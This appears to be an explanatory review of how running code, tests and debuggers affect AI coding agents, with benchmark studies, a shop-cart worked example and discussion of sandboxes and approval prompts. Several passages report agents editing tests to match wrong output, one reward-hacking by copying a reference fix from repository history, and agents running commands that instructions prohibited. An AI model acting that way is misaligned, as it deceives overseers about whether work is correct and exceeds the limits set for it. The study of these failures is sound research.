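# Execution feedback for AI coding agents: its effects on capability and human oversight

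## What is execution feedback, and how does a coding agent use it?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and calls tools in a loop until it judges the task done. Execution feedback is whatever the agent observes by running something, such as a test result, an error message, a printed value or a screenshot of the finished web page. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that can run programs on a developer's own machine. Running programs lets an agent find its own mistakes, but it also lets the agent do things its developer did not intend, so the people who deploy these tools have to consider capability and oversight together.

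### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces output such as text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model tools, runs its tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits. The most general tool is the shell, a text interface that lets an agent run almost any program on a machine.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model responds with a final message.

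Beyond its training, the model has only the information in that growing prompt. If a command has an effect that isn't printed, the effect doesn't appear there. The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window, and when a session approaches it, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost this way.

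The same guide gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads those, edits them and runs the tests again. The order varies because the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. The final test run allows a developer to leave the agent unattended. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that without a check it can run, the agent stops when the work "looks done", and a person has to notice every mistake. This is a vendor's advice rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is clear.

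### Four kinds of feedback on one broken page

An imaginary online shop has two faults on its cart page. A shopper who adds the same £4 mug twice sees a total of £44 instead of £8. A delivery banner also covers the checkout button, so nobody can press it.

The wrong total comes from a common mistake in JavaScript, the programming language used in web pages. The form sends each quantity as text, and the plus sign joins pieces of text, so "1" and "1" make "11". Multiplication then converts the text back into a number, and the cart charges £44 for eleven mugs. The total is correct if the customer adds a mug only once. The agent starts with only a customer's complaint about the cart.

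The agent might begin with the test suite, a collection of small programs that call the shop's functions with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If one test adds the mug twice, the report will show "expected 8, received 44." The agent then has an input that fails and a repeatable way to check a fix. The report also includes a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program stopped. The trace is less useful here because no function crashed. The program stopped at the comparison inside the test, so the trace points there instead of to the line that joined the quantities. A suite also covers only the inputs its author thought of. If the author had written the quantities as numbers instead of text, 1 plus 1 would have made 2, and the test would have passed with the fault still in the code.

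The agent can use the shell to add a temporary line that prints the quantity just before the multiplication. The output is 11, which immediately shifts the agent's search from the price to the quantity. But a print statement shows only what its author chose to print. The text "11" and the number 11 look identical when printed, so the agent still has to suspect that the type matters, print it, and run the program again.

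A debugger pauses a running program so that the agent can inspect its variables and call stack. When paused inside the function that adds an item, it shows both the old quantity and the new one as "1", with quotation marks that identify them as text. The call stack leads back to the form that supplied them. The agent doesn't have to guess in advance which variable to inspect, but it does have to choose a sensible place to pause, and each pause covers only one moment of one run. A debugger also can't establish what the total should have been. Recognising that £44 is wrong requires the price list and an understanding of what a shopper means by adding a mug twice.

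None of this output reveals the covered button. To find it, the agent needs a screenshot. It opens the page in a browser, and the harness returns an image showing a banner where the checkout button should be. The image also shows the £44, which helps only if the agent checks the sum. It does not show which style rule put the banner there or whether the button works once uncovered. To test the button, the agent has to use the page as a customer would. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a task environment for research, has agents write code and operate the resulting software in one episode, partly so that researchers can study when agents choose to look at it.

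The test suite misses the covered button because its tests call functions and compare values. No browser lays out the page, so the banner and the button have no positions on a screen, and one can't cover the other. A test that searches the page's source for a checkout button finds it, and a test that triggers the button's code directly gets the right response because it bypasses the banner. All the tests can therefore pass even though no customer can pay. A test that drives a real browser and clicks at the button's position would catch the fault, but someone has to have written it. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a more ordinary case, in which a user asks for a "like" button and the agent edits the code, runs the tests and hands back something it believes works, which the user then checks by hand. The article proposes giving the agent tools to see, measure or interact with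 the result.

It is not always clear what counts as execution feedback. Reading a file through the shell involves running a program, but it returns only text that was already there. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists compiler messages separately from execution feedback, since a compiler can report an error before the program runs. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) wanted records of an agent working without execution, so they allowed it commands for exploring files but prohibited Python, the test runner, the type checker and the package installers. The agent sometimes attempted prohibited execution anyway, and filtering out the runs where it did removed 35% of the initial set.

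### Feedback during a task and feedback in training

In the cart example, the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, do not change. The feedback enters the prompt, influences the next step, and is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves a note of it.

Developers also use these signals to train models. In reinforcement learning, a program runs tests on the model's code and converts the outcome into a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent working on the cart can read "expected 8, received 44" and look for the reason, but a training procedure that receives only a pass or a fail reinforces whatever produced the pass, even if that wasn't the intended repair. Developers can also train models to imitate recorded runs. Ludwig and colleagues did this but left the tool outputs out of the training objective,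 so that the model learned to produce the actions rather than predict the outputs.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that learned from feedback without any change to the model's weights. After each failed attempt, the model wrote a short account of what went wrong. The agent kept the last few of these notes and read them before the next try. On programming tasks, it judged its own work with unit tests it had written itself.

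Later the same year, *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) turned the cycle of writing and running code into a standard research environment. Most coding benchmarks at the time asked for a program in one pass, and Yang and colleagues objected that a typo could then ruin an answer because the model had no chance to fix it. *SWE-agent* (2024) argued that an ordinary shell served language models poorly, and added commands designed for them, including a file viewer that shows a set number of lines at a time. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025.

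### A command both observes and acts

*InterCode* formally distinguishes the machine's state from what the agent observes. The state *s* includes the machine's files, databases and running programs, and the agent sees only part of it. When the agent issues a command *a* that the machine can execute, the state becomes *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*), where *T* stands for the way the machine responds to commands. The agent also receives an observation *o*, usually some printed text, which can omit changes to the state. For example, a command that deletes a folder typically prints nothing.

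Yang and colleagues could not grade their shell tasks on printed output alone, because some tasks asked for information, such as the number of files in a folder, and others asked for a change, such as moving a file. Their grader therefore also compared the list of files that the agent had added, changed or deleted with the list that a reference command produced, and then checked the contents of the altered files. An agent lost marks if it printed the right answer but left a stray file behind.

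In the shop example, the agent runs the test suite to check the total, but many suites empty and refill a database before they start. This is harmless on a test copy but deletes customers' orders on the live database, and the printed line, "expected 8, received 44", may be the same in both cases. The agent may also press the checkout button, which no test covers, to find out whether it works, and this places an order. A reviewer who later reads the changed lines of code will find no record there of the deleted orders or the new one.

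Some programs can both read information and change state, so they don't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a cautious setting in which the agent automatically runs only read operations known to be safe and needs permission for commands that can change state. Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, can do both. Some of its uses only read, but certain options let it write output to a file or override its configuration, and those require approval.

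Developers use two main controls on what an agent can do. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, limits the files, network and programs the agent can reach, whatever the purpose of a command. By default, Codex can write only in its working folder and has no network access. An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse a proposed action before it runs, so it relies on that person's judgement of the particular case. In its manual mode, Claude Code requests approval before each file edit and shell command.

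Both controls can reduce the feedback the agent gets, because the same command produces both the action and the observation. A sandbox without network access may stop the agent from installing a library that the tests need. In Codex's read-only mode, the agent can read the cart's code but needs permission to run commands, so it cannot find out that the total is £44 until a person agrees.

### How benchmarks score the result

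Much of the research on these agents reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks drawn from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the agent receives the report and the code and must edit the code to solve the problem. A grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set failed before the original developers' fix, and the other already passed. The task counts as resolved only if both sets pass after the agent's edit, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

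While it works, the agent can run the tests already in the project and any it writes itself, but these hidden tests are not part of its execution feedback. The same distinction matters for pass@1, the share of problems a system solves with a single submitted answer. Shinn and colleagues hold that a method cannot claim a pass@1 score if it uses the grading tests before submitting its answer, though it may use tests it writes itself.

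OpenAI has stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model it examined could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for certain tasks, which means the models had been trained on some of the material. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

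A high resolve rate is therefore weak evidence of how good a current model is. Comparisons of one model with and without the ability to run code seem more reliable to me, because the same faulty tests and leaked solutions affect both results. They may still understate the benefit of running code, since a model that remembers a fix has little need to run anything. Hidden tests of this kind can also miss the same bugs as the shop's own suite. If they only call the cart's functions, they will pass once the total is corrected, even if the banner still covers the button.

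## How much does being able to run code improve an agent's results?

On small bug repairs, running code seems to improve an agent's results only slightly. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stopped two commercial agents from running a project's tests, and the average resolve rate fell by 1.25 percentage points. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) found larger gains on engineering calculations, where one model's success rate doubled once it could run its code. These findings are compatible because running code helps when the first attempt is often wrong and the agent has a check that can reveal the mistake, and many small repairs lack at least one of these conditions.

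### Small repairs with and without tests

Lin and colleagues first measured how often agents run tests when nobody limits them. In 7,745 public trajectories from SWE-bench submissions, covering four agents and twelve models, the average was 8.8 test runs per task, ranging from 2 for one agent with GPT-5.2 to almost 19 for another with Claude 4 Sonnet. Tests passed more often late in a trajectory than early. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that agents come to understand the problem better, but it could equally mean that the agent had fixed the bug by then. An experiment is needed to find out whether running tests helps.

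The researchers used the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task set also built from real Python bug reports. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with the much smaller model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted each task once under each of five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. In the most restrictive condition, the prompt prohibited running tests and project scripts, and the researchers left out the libraries that the project needed to run. The second condition allowed one test run, and the third allowed three. The fourth allowed unlimited runs with a reminder that each one had a cost, and the fifth placed no restrictions on what the agent could run. The agents could read and search files in every condition.

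The table gives the percentage of tasks resolved.

| Agent | Task set | No tests | One run | Three runs | Cost reminder | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex | Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex | Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

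With unlimited execution, Claude Code gained 1 and 3 points on the two benchmarks, while Codex lost 1 point on Lite and gained 2 on Verified. The average gain across these four results was 1.25 points. OpenCode's average was the same with and without execution. None of the six differences between no execution and unlimited execution was statistically significant.

The savings were much larger for Claude Code than for Codex. Without tests, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and finished in about half the time. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and less than 1% fewer on Verified, where it saved no time. Claude Code had been completing about seven test runs per task and Codex fewer than three, so Codex had fewer runs to cut. Codex also used several times as many tokens as Claude Code even without tests. A company that goes without execution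 also avoids maintaining a working installation of every project its agents repair, which the token counts don't include.

### Why the tests changed so few outcomes

An agent can run a program before editing it, to reproduce the bug and see where it occurs. But Claude Code could usually find the right file by reading. Among the tasks it solved both with and without execution, it ran the program before editing in 55%, and fewer than half of those runs produced anything that pointed to the faulty code. It found the right file in over 97% of these tasks in either condition. A high rate is expected here, because fixing a bug almost always requires finding the right file. But on the tasks it failed in both conditions, it still edited a correct file about 85% of the time, again with almost no difference between conditions.

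The commercial agents often had nothing left to correct after their first edit. They made a single edit in 54–66% of their attempts, whether or not they could run tests. If that edit is right, running tests confirms it and uses tokens but doesn't change the resolve rate.

An agent's own tests may pass even when its edit is wrong. Lin and colleagues examined tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution. When the agent tested its repair, at least one test run passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex, but the benchmark's hidden tests then rejected the repair. This is a low bar for self-validation, because one passing run of an old, unrelated test is enough. The paper also lists 58 such failures for Claude Code in one table and 84 in another, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, this discrepancy is too small to explain away the gap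 between the agents' own test results and those of the hidden tests.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) gives an example of how a wrong repair can pass an agent's own tests. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, had a bug that doubled a figure's resolution each time a program saved and reloaded it on a high-resolution screen. The library's developers fixed it with three lines that restore the original value before saving. None of 19 agents solved the task. The best one found the right file and understood the doubling, but it changed four other files that control how figures appear on screen. The paper identifies twelve small repairs like this that no agent got right, and reports that the agents' fixes ran and passed the agents' own tests. Such tests can miss the real fault because an agent that thinks the fault is in the display will naturally test the display.

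### What a gap of 1.25 points can establish

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. On the 200 tasks in Lin and colleagues' study, Claude Code solved 15 only with execution and 11 only without it. Their significance test uses just these 26 tasks. If execution made no difference, each would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split of 15 to 11 would be unsurprising. The difference is (15 − 11)/200, or 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about √26/200, or 2.5 points. A rough 95% interval therefore runs from 3 points worse with execution to 7 points better, so the results are also consistent with a gain that many developers would pay for.

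Lin and colleagues also tested whether the gap was smaller than 5 points in either direction. Only one of the six combinations of agent and task set, Codex on Verified, passed. They attribute the other five failures to the small sample. The experiment makes a large benefit on these tasks unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

The ban was also incomplete. When its instructions prohibited tests, Claude Code still completed 0.55 to 0.59 test runs per task, although only about 0.4 per task showed whether something passed or failed, compared with about 5 when it had no limit. When the researchers blocked the test commands in the harness itself, Claude Code resolved 63% of the Verified tasks, against 67% with free execution. The 4-point gap is again too small to be significant, but it's the largest in the main comparisons and comes from the cleanest version of the ban. A plain Python interpreter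 also stayed available, so an agent could check a small point about the language without running the project, which makes "no tests" a more accurate name for the condition than "no execution".

The models may also have remembered the original fixes, which would hide some of the benefit of testing, and this is harder to rule out. Lin and colleagues compared the repairs each agent wrote with and without tests, and found identical ones in 24% of tasks for Claude Code and 1% for Codex. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely as the main explanation, but a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently each time. They also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified. But the fixes themselves were public before then, and the agent using that model solves only about a tenth of the tasks, so its results are weak evidence about agents that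 solve two-thirds.

Lin and colleagues reject the idea that execution matters more on complicated repairs, partly because Claude Code did better without execution on Verified tasks whose original fix changed four or more separate passages of code. It solved six of these 13 tasks without execution and three with it. On the other 87 tasks, it solved 58 without execution and 64 with it. Thirteen tasks seem too few to determine how the benefit changes with difficulty.

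### Calculations where running code helped more

Hamdi and colleagues studied finite element analysis, which engineers use to work out how a structure bends or vibrates. The method divides the structure into small pieces and solves equations that connect them. A program for this can run without error and still return a believable but wrong number, so checking that it doesn't crash isn't enough.

Models had five attempts at writing each of 17 functions from detailed specifications, and the output of their code was compared with that of reference programs. In the single-pass condition, the model wrote its answer in one response without running any code. Six of the models also worked in two harnesses that let them run and revise their code. In SimpleAgent, the model could either run Python or submit an answer, and had to run Python at least once before submitting. OpenHands, a general-purpose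 coding agent, added a full shell, file editing, web browsing and other tools. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct.

| Model | Single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 65.9 | 44.7 |

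All six models improved in SimpleAgent, by between 2 and 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest in a single pass, gained the most. On one task, a vibrating elastic bar, its correct answers rose from zero to five out of five attempts. Choosing a stronger model can still help more than letting a weaker one run its code. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest model in a single pass, was correct 87.1% of the time without running anything, more often than any of these six with execution.

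More tools did not reliably help. Kimi K3 did worse in OpenHands than in a single pass, partly because it ran out of tokens. On one task that it had answered correctly all five times, it used its whole budget in every OpenHands attempt without submitting an answer. Token or time limits ended 83 of the 510 OpenHands attempts, compared with nine in SimpleAgent. But these limits don't explain every decline, since GPT-5.6 Luna also went from five correct answers to none on another task despite submitting an answer every time.

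This comparison is less controlled than the one on repairs. Lin and colleagues took away the tests but kept the agent loop, whereas the single-pass models here had neither. Some of the gain may therefore come from having several turns to think and rewrite. OpenHands also had internet access, and some of its runs downloaded material from an earlier version of the benchmark. Even so, a rise from 33% to 66% is hard to explain without the feedback, and SimpleAgent had no internet access.

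The gains were less consistent when Hamdi and colleagues measured whether a model succeeded every time. For a task with *c* correct answers in five attempts, they estimated the chance that three attempts would all be correct as C(*c*,3)/C(5,3), where C(*n*,3) is the number of ways to choose three items from *n*. With three correct answers out of five, this is 1/10, even though any three of the five attempts would include at least one correct answer. Running code in SimpleAgent raised GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of at least one success in three attempts from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its chance of three successes went from 38.8% to 38.2%. The improvement therefore helps a developer who can recognise the correct answer much more than one who takes the first answer.

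Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code Pairs*, trained models on recorded dialogues about translating programs from one language to another. When they removed the execution feedback from the dialogues, one model's score on Fortran-to-C++ translation fell only from 74.10% to 73.93%, and its score on translation from C++ to CUDA, a language for graphics processors, rose from 64.20% to 65.72%. This doesn't contradict the gains above, because they removed the feedback from the training data, not from a working agent. When another of their models received its compiler errors during the task and had three chances to fix them, its Fortran score rose from 75.3% to 82.2%.

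### When an agent's own tests mislead it

Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 attempts in which an agent submitted a wrong answer. The agent had tested its code in every attempt, but in 73% of them the tests left out relevant conditions, and in 70% they relied on general properties that wrong code can also satisfy. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for three-dimensional structures only on a cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape.

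In 28.5% of the failures, the test and the code contained the same mistake. In one case, Kimi K3 misread the meaning of a material property and used that misreading both to write the function and to work out the test's expected answer. The test passed, but four of the benchmark's five checks failed. In another 12%, the agent changed the test, or how it read the result, instead of fixing the code. Kimi K3 once replaced the correct expected stress in a test with a calculation that matched its own wrong output.

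Other language models did this sorting. Three of them agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the rest. The study also has no matching figures for successful attempts, whose tests may have been just as thin. If so, thin tests would not distinguish failed attempts from successful ones.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that test quality matters. It splits the work between two agents. A test agent reads the bug report and writes a test without seeing any repair. The harness accepts the test only if the test fails on the faulty code, and then freezes it. A repair agent edits the program, receives the test's output and can revise up to five times, but can't change the test. If the test passes, the harness submits the repair.

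A test can fail on the faulty code and still be wrong. In the shop example, a test agent might treat the same mug added twice as one mug and write a test that requires a total of £4. This test fails when the cart shows £44, so the harness accepts it. It also fails after a correct repair, when the total is £8. A repair agent that relies on the test will then break the corrected code.

To measure this, Tao and colleagues also ran each test on the program with its original fix, which the agents never saw. For only 22.2% of tasks, Qwen 3.5, the open model they used for both roles, wrote a test that failed cleanly on the faulty program and passed on the fixed one.

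Tests of that quality lowered the repair agent's results on SWE-bench Verified. It resolved 61.2% of tasks without a separate test, 57.3% with tests written by the same model, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model. The repair agent was the same in all three cases, so the differences came from the tests.

Tao and colleagues then trained the test agent until 62.2% of its tests met both requirements, and trained the repair agent separately. Together, the two agents resolved 72.6% of tasks. Most of that improvement came from better repairs, since the trained repair agent resolved 68.3% without a separate test. Adding the tests raised the result by 4.3 points, but it also used extra computing that the researchers did not give the repair agent when it worked alone.

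A separate tester also seemed to help with the engineering calculations. Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the code while Claude Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source or Astra's reasoning. The pair was correct in 92.9% of attempts, compared with 82.4% for Astra and 87.1% for Fable working alone in a single pass. The study had no runs in which a model tested its own code, so it can't show how much of the gain came from separating the roles rather than from running code at all.

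In one attempt with the roles reversed, Fable's first program matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra tested it with other loads and shapes and found errors, which Fable traced to two separate mistakes in the mathematics. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark's checks. Using separate agents makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a tester that reads the same specification can misunderstand it in the same way.

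### Reading before editing and checking afterwards

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that read more before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on tests and other checks also solved more, but the correlation was weaker (0.50).

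One task required a one-line fix to stop Django, a web framework, from losing digits in decimal numbers. Two agents attempted it with the same harness, taking 37 and 36 steps. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet solved the task after reading the code, reproducing the bug, making one edit and checking it several times. The agent using GPT-4 found the right file but introduced 28 syntax errors over many edits, never ran the project's test suite, and did not solve the task.

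A long run is not a reliable sign that an agent will fail. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but agents also take more steps on harder tasks and fail those tasks more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were slightly longer on average (44.0 steps versus 39.6). A developer who stops an agent only because it is taking a long time may stop one that would have succeeded.

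These correlations don't show that more testing would make a given agent better. Stronger models may both test more and write better repairs. The model mattered much more than the harness. Within one harness, changing the model moved the resolve rate by as much as 51.5 points, while moving Claude 4 Sonnet between harnesses changed it by 3.8 points. One agent used 0.1% of its steps for checks and still resolved 78% of the tasks, about as many as the best agent, which used 39% of its steps for checks. This fits the small effect Lin and colleagues found when they took the tests away.

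Strong agents also spent 35–37% of their steps on checks whether the repair was small or large. If an agent tests an obvious one-line fix as heavily as a difficult change, many of its test runs will only confirm what was already right. It would probably do better to save those runs for changes it has reason to doubt.

### When running code should help

Running code helps most when the first attempt is often wrong but the model can correct it. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested two small models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. After a second try using the results of running its code, Llama 3.2 rose from 46.7% to 57.3%, while Qwen2.5-Coder rose only from 81.5% to 85.1%. But a low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain. On the SWE-bench repairs, OpenCode failed most tasks even though it kept revising. In the failed cases where it tested its repair, it got a passing test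 only 11% of the time, so it usually had evidence of a problem but couldn't fix it.

The feedback also has to be specific. *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control* (2026) describes models writing programs that decide how fast a computer sends data over a network. After two rounds of feedback, every program compiled and passed the checks needed to load it into the operating system. Some still performed badly on the network, even though the model had also received feedback on performance. The compiler's messages could identify a faulty function or variable, but a poor performance score doesn't show which line to change.

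Long output can hurt an agent's results by filling its context window. OpenCode did best when limited to one test run. It submitted a repair for three-quarters of the tasks under that limit, but only about half with no limit. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to test output crowding its context of about 65,000 tokens. They treat this as a problem of small models, but Kimi K3's exhausted budgets suggest that larger models can also use too much of their budget on checking. A harness could save context by returning only the failing tests and the relevant part of the error.

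An agent also needs a check with a reliable expected answer, which could come from a test written by the project's developers, a known solution or a separate tester. The model that writes the best code does not always write the best tests. When Hamdi and colleagues asked models only to write tests, 49.9% of Claude Fable 5.1's tests accepted correct code and rejected the faulty versions, compared with 74.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a much weaker programmer. A developer choosing a model to check another's work should therefore look at how well it writes tests, because its coding score may not predict this.

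Running code should help most when the answer isn't in the source code. Lin and colleagues mention performance tuning and some security problems as tasks where execution may matter more, but they did not test either. Their reasoning is sound for performance tuning. An agent asked to make the shop's cart page load faster might read the code and suspect a database query, but it has to run the query to find out how long it takes, because that depends on the machine and on how many orders the database holds. The same is true of setting up a project on a new computer, where an installation can fail because of a library version that appears nowhere in the project's files.

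## Does a debugger help an agent that already has a shell?

A debugger seems to add little for an agent that already has a shell, unless researchers redesign it for language models. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) tested two agents with shells and found that adding a debugger raised their success rates by less than 1.5 percentage points. Replacing the shell with the debugger lowered success rates by 7 points for one model and 16 for the other. Other researchers report larger gains, mostly when a second agent operates the debugger or the interface summarises the debugger's findings.

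### Finding one bug with print statements and with breakpoints

*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) describes a bug in Faker, a Python library that generates made-up data. A user asked for a random date up to a week ago, and the program crashed because the start of its date range came after the end. The error report gave the start as 0 and the end as −604,800. Programs often store a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so the library had placed the end of the range a week before 1970.

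An agent that uses print statements works backwards from the crash. It might first find the code that calculated −604,800, print the values used there, and rerun the test. The output would show that the code had subtracted seven days from 0 instead of from the current time. To find the source of the 0, the agent would add a second print statement to the function that supplies the current time and rerun the test. This time the output would be 1 January 1970. The agent would then read that function and find that it sometimes falls back on this date. Finally, it would fix the fallback and remove the print statements.

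Without a debugger, an agent has to guess which value to print, edit the code to print it, and run the code again. In Garg and Huang's comparison, the agent without a debugger did this many times without finding the cause of the bug. It eventually rewrote the test and submitted a wrong fix.

An agent with a debugger can set a breakpoint in the test to pause the program at a chosen line, then step through the date calculation and check what each function returns. Garg and Huang's debugging agent did this, saw the current-time function return 1 January 1970, and found the cause without editing the program. They chose this bug to illustrate their system, so the example shows how a debugger can help but not how often it does.

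### The case for inspecting a live program

The main advantage of a debugger is that the agent can look at one value and then decide what to look at next while the program is still paused. It can also test a repair before writing it. In *InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agent pauses a program, changes a value in memory and lets the program continue to see whether the error disappears. In the shop example, the agent could pause just before the cart joins the two quantities and convert them from text to numbers. If the total then comes to £8, the agent has confirmed the cause without changing a file.

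Some code editors already give agents debugging tools. JetBrains' *Agentic debugging* explains how outside agents can set breakpoints, step through code and inspect variables in IntelliJ IDEA, the company's code editor. Cursor, another code editor, has a Debug Mode that uses logging instead. Kozy and Slepak, in *debug mode*, describe how its agent adds logging lines to the program and asks the user to reproduce the bug. They claim that this fixes bugs that models working alone could not, but this is the vendor's own account.

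An agent with a shell can in principle start a debugger itself, because Python's standard debugger, pdb, is an ordinary text program. Researchers therefore usually test whether a dedicated debugger tool, which keeps a session open between commands, improves on the shell alone.

### Replacing the shell with a debugger

Most earlier studies added a debugger to an agent's existing tools, often along with a second agent to run it, which makes it hard to isolate the debugger's contribution. Magnuson and colleagues compared an agent that had a shell with one that had pdb instead. They ran each agent three times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using two open-weight models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Both agents had the same tools for reading files, editing them and running tests, so the debugger agent still received test results. It could also run Python scripts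 for setup, but no other commands.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because only the debugger agent had a restriction on editing. In pilot runs, it had often edited files without ever inspecting the program's state, so Magnuson and colleagues blocked its edits until it had run one successful debugger command. They restored the block each time the harness summarised the conversation and started a fresh context. Both agents could see the tests that would grade them, which SWE-bench normally hides, so their success rates aren't comparable with published scores. In an early run, the shell agent reward-hacked by applying the reference solution it found in the repository's history, so the researchers removed that history.

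In the table, pass@1 is the average success rate over the three runs, and pass@2 is the estimated chance that at least one of two runs succeeds. All figures are percentages.

| Tools | Nemotron, pass@1 | Nemotron, pass@2 | GPT-OSS, pass@1 | GPT-OSS, pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7 | 62.7 | 56.7 | 64.7 |
| Debugger | 49.6 | 55.9 | 40.3 | 47.8 |
| Shell and debugger together | 58.1 | 64.7 | 57.9 | 65.3 |
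| One shell run and one debugger run | – | 60.3 | – | 60.0 |

The standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.6 to 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the shell and the debugger. Agents with both tools did about as well as those with only a shell, which suggests that agents with only a debugger did worse because they lacked a shell, not because the debugger hindered them. GPT-OSS used roughly twice as many tokens per solved task with the debugger as with the shell, while Nemotron used a similar number with either tool.

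These tasks may not be the best test of a debugger. Even running tests had only a small average benefit on similar repairs, as the previous section described. The debugger's disadvantage was about the same for small and medium-sized repairs. But only 22 of the 500 reference solutions changed three or more files, too few for Magnuson and colleagues to tell whether a debugger would help with more complicated bugs.

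### Estimating success over repeated runs

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs solves a task. Suppose an agent has made *n* runs on a task and *c* of them succeeded. Researchers then estimate pass@*k* as

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) again counts the possible choices of *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every run failed.

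Magnuson and colleagues extended this to different agents, each contributing one run. For a shell agent with *c*₁ successes and a debugger agent with *c*₂, both out of *n* runs, the estimate is

cross-agent pass@2 = 1 − [(*n* − *c*₁)/*n*] × [(*n* − *c*₂)/*n*].

The two fractions are the agents' failure rates, and their product is the chance that both runs fail. For *k* agents, the formula multiplies *k* failure rates. It assumes the runs are independent.

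Suppose the shell agent solved a task in two of its three runs and the debugger agent solved it in one of three. Only one shell run failed, so none of the three possible pairs of shell runs contains two failures, and the estimated chance that at least one of two shell runs solves the task is 1 − 0/3 = 1. For one run of each agent, the estimate is 1 − (1/3 × 2/3) = 7/9, or about 78%.

An estimate of 1 doesn't mean that two new shell runs would be certain to solve this task. If the shell agent's true success rate were 2/3, two new runs would both fail one time in nine, so the true chance of at least one success would be 8/9. With three runs, the formula can only give 0 for no successes, 2/3 for one, and 1 for two or three. These values would average out to 8/9 if the researchers repeated the three runs many times. The estimates are therefore informative only when averaged over many tasks.

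### Why single runs made the tools look complementary

When the shell agent and the debugger agent each ran once, each solved some tasks that the other missed. Chance could produce this result even if the two tools were equally good on every task, so it doesn't show that the tools suit different bugs. If each agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, a single run of each would produce, on average, 25 tasks that only the shell agent solved and 25 that only the debugger agent solved. Two runs of the shell agent would differ from each other just as much.

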